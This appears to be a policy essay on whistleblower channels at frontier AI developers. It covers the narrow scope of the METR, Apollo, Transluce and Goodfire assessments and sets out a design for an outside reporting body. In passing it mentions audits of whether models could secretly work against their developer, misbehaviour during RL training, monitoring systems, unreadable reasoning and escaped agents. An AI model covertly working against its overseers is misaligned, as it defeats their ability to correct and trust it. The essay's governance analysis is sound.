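| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices, with employee-like access | No company veto, limited redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, with six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
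| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models, including during training | Will publish findings, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

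METR can choose what to examine first within the one training run it covers, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR reached only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out. That is a serious gap for anyone hoping to raise a concern through the evaluators. If a researcher believes her managers launched a model before finishing a test they had promised, her complaint does not clearly fall within any of the four subjects.

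Korbak said the terms showed that Altman's promise had been an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to "quietly walk back". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for embedded assessments yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Both sides' comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company may well extend the access later, but in November it announced short projects that give assessors much less access than an employee has.

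The two companies also chose their own evaluators. Neither the reported terms nor the accord, as the companies describe it, gives a regulator the control over the evaluators that the NRC had over Little Harbor at Millstone.

### Taking a concern to an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator works down the corridor from an engineer, who learns that her manager switched off a monitoring alert so a training run could finish on time. She tells him this was dangerous, and he tells her to drop it.

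At Anthropic she could probably start the conversation herself. The company encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The Journal adds that some subjects are off limits, including model architectures (the models' internal designs), because Anthropic considers them especially likely to leak. The engineer could therefore mention the alert. But if she thought a new design was making a model's reasoning impossible to read, a concern close to Balesni's at OpenAI, she could not describe the design to METR.

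OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom it has approved to speak to Apollo. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo with a concern, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with her, so OpenAI will know that she has approached Apollo before she has explained what is wrong. OpenAI says that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but the company decides whether they can.

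That also answers the question of privacy for most of OpenAI's staff, but the answer is less clear at Anthropic. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff, but Reuters does not say whether Anthropic agreed. METR's team uses company hardware and internal tools. A message sent through either may leave a record on Anthropic's systems, so a conversation in METR's office would be safer.

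Even if the engineer is on OpenAI's list, her information may identify her later. Apollo cannot publish anything based on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo has access to monitoring systems, so it might find that the alert was off without relying on her word. It would be much harder to prove what her manager said when she objected, because there may be no record of it. Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the conversation, which could identify her because only she and her manager were there.

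Caution about publishing what employees say is reasonable, because an employee might be mistaken or might have misunderstood a safe order. But under this rule, Apollo can publish an employee's evidence against OpenAI only if OpenAI vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that Apollo had been unable to publish something, but not that a manager had ignored a warning. The NRC may also check a worker's account before accepting it, but it does not need the plant owner's permission to publish what it found.

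The accounts of Anthropic's terms in Reuters, the Journal and UA.News, and of OpenAI's terms in thezvi, Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio, mention no promise to keep an employee's name from the company and no special protection for her after she reports a concern. The full contracts may say more, but a worker cannot rely on a protection she hasn't been told about. She would have to depend on her employer's general promises and on laws that do not clearly cover reports to a private evaluator. Korbak had an official role in talking to METR, and by his account OpenAI still dismissed him for how he did it.

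The engineer also needs someone to turn the alert back on. At Anthropic, METR can publish her concern without the company's approval, subject to redactions, and publication could embarrass the company into acting. Apollo's two reports may come too late for a training run already under way. Neither evaluator can order a company to stop the run, and neither can pass her concern to a regulator with that power, as Little Harbor could at Millstone.

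## How a third-party channel for an AI developer could be built

Suppose an engineer in California works on an AI model that her company will release in ten days. In its published safety framework, the company promises to test whether each new model can carry out a cyberattack without human help. The records show that this model passed. But she believes the company tested an earlier version, retrained the model and never repeated the test. Twelve people, including her, know what happened.

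Her manager says the retraining was too minor to matter, and he may be right. To help her, an outsider would have to find out which version the company tested and judge whether the difference matters, both before the release.

### Four places she could go

The table assumes that each design exists and works as intended. At present, AI companies have only some evaluators on site, with narrower powers.

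| | Regulator's allegation office | Neutral collector | Joint council | Evaluator or ombudsman inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she may disclose | The test records, in confidence | An account of the event, with few technical details | Whatever the company has agreed the council may see | Whatever the company's contract with the evaluator or ombudsman allows |
| Who learns her name | Agency staff on the case | The collector, until it removes her name | Council members, including senior company officers | The evaluator or ombudsman, and the company if it controls who may talk to them |
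| Who judges the technical claim | The agency's engineers | Nobody | An expert acceptable to all sides | The evaluator, while an ombudsman does not rule on it |
| Who can delay the release | The agency, if the law allows it | Only the company | The chief executive, bound by an advance promise | Only the company, unless the contract says otherwise |
| What happens if the company dismisses her | She can file a legal complaint, which reveals her name | The collector cannot help | The council can try to postpone or reverse it | She depends on company policy and general law |

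A regulator like the NRC could compare the two versions and hold the release until the company repeated the test. No American agency has that power over AI models. The Irish Times reports that Representative Ro Khanna called in September 2026 for Congress to create an AI regulator. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis of a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed, notes that most of what the framework needs to work, including institutions to assess models, has yet to be built.

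The agency would also need to be much faster than the NRC, which gave itself 30 days to send a worker its first letter. If the agency took that long, this model would have been on the market for nearly three weeks by the time the letter was sent.

A neutral collector like NASA would be more useful to the colleague who forgot to repeat the test. He could explain how the release checklist let him miss it, and the collector might discover that three other developers had made the same mistake, though probably too late to help the engineer. The collector would also struggle to disguise the source, because so few companies make such models that a bulletin about a cyberattack test on a model released that month would nearly identify the company.

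If the company had a council like Hanford's, it could promise in advance to delay a release for a few days while the council examined her claim. But the council members from the company could refuse to agree to a recommendation, and they would need to keep refusing for only ten days.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes a milder version, in which an engineer who finds a severe flaw can tell an outside ethics board, and the board can alert the company's directors. Staff would have to know about the board and trust it, and at least one board member would need relevant expertise.

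An evaluator already inside the company could open the test log the same afternoon an employee raised a concern, while an ombudsman could only explain the employee's options or carry a message. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) suggests internal auditors as another contact for whistleblowers. They could give the board information that senior managers had not filtered, but they would still work for the company.

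None of these insiders could stop the release unless the company gave them that power. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving safety staff the authority to delay a release without being overridden by managers under pressure to ship.

### How twelve suspects become two

Whichever design she uses, her manager may try to work out who reported the missing test. Suppose two of the twelve decided to skip it, and four others, including the engineer, objected in a meeting.

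| What the manager assumes | People who fit | Chance of picking the right one at random |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who knew could have reported it | 12 | 8% |
| The two who made the decision did not | 10 | 10% |
| The reporter had objected in the meeting | 4 | 25% |
| The reporter had also opened a particular log, as only two of the four had | 2 | 50% |

Removing the engineer's name does nothing to change these numbers. Leaving out the log would help, but the reviewer may need it.

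The manager cannot be sure that the reporter objected in the meeting. If each of the four objectors is four times as likely to report as each of the six who stayed quiet, the chance that the engineer made the report is 4 in 22, or about 18 per cent. For a quiet colleague it is under 5 per cent. So anonymity gives the least protection to people who argued openly. The Irish Times describes staff at AI companies sharing their worries in office messaging channels, so there may be a written record of who raised concerns.

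The manager might also punish the wrong person. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends protecting anyone an employer perceives as a whistleblower. That would cover the other three objectors.

Routine checks can hide a report better than deleting names does. Suppose a manager thinks somebody may report a missing test. If reviewers ask about tests only after a complaint, he can infer from their question that somebody has complained. He can't infer this if they ask about tests routinely.

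Reviewers could also check a quarter of all tests at random. In eight similar cases, four would involve a report, and reviewers would ask about all four. They would also ask about one of the other four, on average. Four of the five questions would then follow a report, so a manager who was asked could still be 80 per cent sure that somebody had complained. If reviewers check every required test before every release, the manager can't learn from being asked whether anybody complained.

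Interviews can work the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which considers how countries could check each other's compliance, suggests that relevant employees visit a secure building, where each could disclose a small amount of information. If all twelve went, a visit would not single anyone out. Interviewing a company's whole workforce would be impractical, but twelve short interviews might take two days.

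### What transfers badly from older industries

The engineer's case is legally easier than many because the company promised the test in its published framework, and California law lets staff report a large developer for breaking such a promise. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a federal law also gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She could therefore show the log to the Attorney General's office.

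If the company had never promised the test, she might still think it dangerous to release the model without one. But without a suspected violation, she would lose that immunity and could be sued or even prosecuted for showing the log to anyone outside the company. The Institute for Law & AI recommends protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers even if nobody has broken the law. Lawmakers worried about trade secrets could limit this protection to reports made to a secure government office.

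Even that standard may be hard to meet. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a specific danger is difficult to prove because experts disagree widely about AI risks. It describes a proposal to protect people who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The engineer could meet that test without estimating the odds of a cyberattack, but so could people with much vaguer fears.

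The trade-secret immunity does not cover reports to a private council or evaluator, so the company would have to agree to such disclosures in writing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested a similar arrangement for sharing information about AI incidents, in which a neutral third party would sign a non-disclosure agreement with each developer and remove identifying details.

Qualified reviewers would also be hard to find. Few people can judge whether retraining has made a cyberattack test out of date, and many of them work for the companies a channel would oversee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges the shortage but notes that demand for product testing eventually produced competent laboratories. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year. Ten reviewers on that pay would cost $5.6 million a year, which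 large developers could afford much more easily than a charity.

Equity makes up 44 to 57 per cent of that pay, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. A dismissed nuclear technician mainly loses wages, which a court can calculate from her payslips, but an AI engineer may also lose shares that double in value before her case ends. Existing whistleblower laws do not explicitly cover equity, though courts may award it. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, had nearly $2 million of vested equity at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

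Foreign staff also risk losing their right to stay in the country. Ganz and Koch propose letting these workers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that what they disclosed happened. An AI company cannot grant that permission, but it could pay for an immigration lawyer.

### Proposals based on aviation and other models

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national hub, partly modelled on NASA's system, where companies, researchers and the public could voluntarily report AI incidents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that does not regulate AI companies, would probably run it. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year. People could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The proposal also calls for legal protection for employees who report credible threats.

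Unlike NASA, the hub could investigate credible threats further and share them with senior officials in other departments. That might get the engineer a quicker response, but more people would know about her report.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) also favours NIST, partly because of its excellent relationships with industry. NIST's AI safety consortium has nearly 300 members. These relationships may reassure companies that report their own failures but could worry an employee who wants to accuse a company.

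*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also uses NASA's system as an example of confidential reporting. But the system it proposes would collect reports of incidents that happen after a model's release, which is too late for the engineer's warning.

The largest industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance published in draft in August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. Organisations would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaviour by AI agents and near misses. The engineer's company could report the missing test, but if it refused, it is unclear whether SAFE would help her.

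In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, compares SAFE with NASA's reporting system. He once misheard a garbled radio message, entered restricted airspace and reported the mistake to NASA. He trusted NASA partly because it was a public body, whereas governments would be only "non-controlling observers" in SAFE. He wants individual reports to stay confidential and their lessons to be public.

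Justin Philip Flores, a reader of the article, replied that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies the immunity that pilots receive. He added that air traffic controllers can see a plane even if its pilot reports nothing, while the public may hear about an escaped AI agent only if the company discloses it.

One answer to Flores is to protect the engineer's forgetful colleague from punishment for an honest mistake but give the company no immunity for releasing an untested model. Routine checks of test records could catch some mistakes that nobody reports, as radar does in aviation.

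The federal government has not filled this gap. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House's framework for advanced AI includes no process for companies to publicly report incidents that their models cause before release. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack shows the need for stronger information-sharing requirements.

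*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) makes the proposal closest to the NRC's allegation office, though it draws mainly on financial regulation. The proposed office would receive and investigate tips about violations of AI rules, advise people who are unsure whether to report, and pay successful whistleblowers a share of any penalty. The American financial regulators that Beri and Baker cite pay 10 to 30 per cent. At those rates, the engineer would receive at most $300,000 from California's maximum penalty of $1 million for most breaches of its AI safety law. This is about six months of the median pay that Ganz and Koch cite. Beri and Baker therefore recommend larger penalties or a larger share.

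One study of 30 cases, chosen at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers, found that employers retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of them. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. The researchers acknowledge that famous cases are not representative.

Barkett and colleagues also propose no-fault reporting and a rule that companies must answer safety objections in writing. They base their argument on the *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island and Boeing's 737 MAX. They acknowledge that these cases show how safety standards can slip but do not establish that the same is happening at AI companies.

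### Objections to an outside channel

Companies have good reason to fear leaks. The Institute for Law & AI warns that an overly broad law could let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring one of the competitor's employees. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals. But the engineer can leave the log on the company's own system and give the reviewer the test's name, the two version numbers and the log's location, so that the reviewer can read it there. The channel's files would still attract spies, so the channel should collect little information and delete it early.

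Staff may also object that they already have enough places to report. Boeing's workers had several channels and didn't know which to use. A new channel is worth adding only if it does something the others do not, such as checking a technical claim within days. It should also forward reports that belong elsewhere, so that staff don't have to understand the whole system before asking for help.

The effect on internal debate is harder to predict. If a researcher's message might end up with an outside reviewer, managers may start making sensitive decisions in unrecorded calls. But *Call on AI Companies*, an AIWI campaign statement, cites data showing that three-quarters of people who received awards from the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to resolve their concerns internally. This suggests that an outside option need not replace internal discussion, though the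 data cover only successful whistleblowers. Requiring managers to answer objections in writing would encourage debate inside the company. Some staff will be afraid to object internally, so they should not have to do so before using the third-party channel.

Some reports will be wrong or malicious. Beri and Baker argue that the main danger is a false report that succeeds, so the quality of checking matters more than the number of bad tips. The US securities regulator received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 people sift them, which is roughly 500 to 830 tips per person. An AI channel would need far more staff per report. It could also require a reviewer to find a real discrepancy before anyone asks for a delay, so that a mistaken report would usually take up only a few hours of the company's time.

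Evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have outside funding, and access that does not depend on the developer's co-operation. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the proposal by Croxton and colleagues, published another in September 2026 for a clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally. Without a law, companies could at least sign multi-year contracts that they cannot end early, which would reduce the pressure on evaluators until the contracts came up for renewal.

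### A specification

One workable design would put reviewers inside each company but have them answer to an outside body funded by several developers. Companies could set this up by contract, and lawmakers could later give it legal force.

| Part | Terms | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A board with two members chosen by developers, two by staff advocates and three neutral experts chosen by the other four. No company can dismiss a reviewer, and leaving takes two years' notice. | Watts Bar and Hanford show the danger of letting a company end the arrangement. The numbers are judgement. |
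| Funding | Developers pay into a common fund two years in advance, in proportion to revenue. | Judgement |
| Scope | Dangers and broken safety commitments, whether or not they break a law. Open to employees, contractors and outside evaluators, including people reporting their own mistakes. | Legal gaps support the wide scope. Its effect on reporting is untested. |
| Secure intake | In person or from a personal device, with only the facts needed to find the records. Two intake staff know the name. Anonymous reporters get a code for replies. | Research supports protecting identity. The limit of two is judgement. |
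| Deadlines | If a release is less than 30 days away, an acknowledgement within one day and a first finding within three working days. Otherwise, seven days and three months. | The longer limits come from EU law. The shorter ones are judgement. |
| Escalation | A reviewer who confirms a discrepancy can hold the release for up to five working days. If the company refuses, the reviewer tells a government authority and publishes the refusal. | Millstone supports linking findings to permission to operate. A contractual hold is untested. |
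| Non-retaliation | For 90 days after a report, the company must prove that any punishment was unrelated. An outsider reviews dismissals before they take effect. Pay continues and shares vest during a dispute. Staff can enforce these terms in court. | Millstone offers some evidence for early review. The rest is judgement, partly based on existing law. |
| Published statistics | Yearly totals for all companies together, covering reports, response times, confirmed problems, holds, repairs and retaliation complaints. | NASA and the NRC show that publication is practical. Combining companies to protect reporters is judgement. |

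The 90-day rule comes from Ganz and Koch, who base it on a California law. The rule would help the engineer if her manager dismissed her a week after the report, but he could wait until day 91. So a dismissal at any time after the report also needs an outside review.

Suppose she reports the missing test on a Monday, and the release is due on Thursday of the following week. By the first Thursday, a reviewer has read the log and confirmed that nobody tested the final version. The company needs four days to run the test, so it can finish by Monday and still release the model on time if it passes. An early report may therefore cause no delay, whereas one made the day before the release almost certainly would.

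The reviewer may also conclude that the manager was right about the retraining. The engineer should then get a written explanation and keep her protection, because her concern was reasonable. People should lose protection only if they knowingly make a false report.

### What to measure after a year

An independent auditor could check a random sample of required tests to find out how many skipped tests staff had not reported through the channel. If the auditor found that the company had skipped six, and staff had already reported three of them, the channel had picked up half of the skipped tests in the sample. The company could repeat the check the next year to see whether that share had risen.

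The auditor could also submit invented concerns, as Soltes did with company hotlines, and have technical experts grade the answers. Only a few people should know which concerns are invented, and nobody should delay a release because of one.

An outside survey could find staff who saw a safety problem and told nobody, and ask them why. AIWI is campaigning for companies to publish data on employees' awareness and trust as well as on outcomes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets criteria for comparing governance systems, including whether official incident records have appeared since 2024. Published records would let outsiders check more than whether a reporting form exists.

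For each confirmed problem, the reviewer should return after three months to see whether the repair is still in place. In the engineer's case, the reviewer would check whether the company now repeats the cyberattack test after retraining.

Retaliation will take longest to measure. The outside body could compare the careers and share grants of people who reported concerns with those of colleagues who didn't, but the results would be uncertain with only a few reporters. If managers punished one reporter in five and ten people reported, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that none of the ten was punished. A first year without retaliation would be encouraging, but staff would need several more to be confident that reporting was safe.
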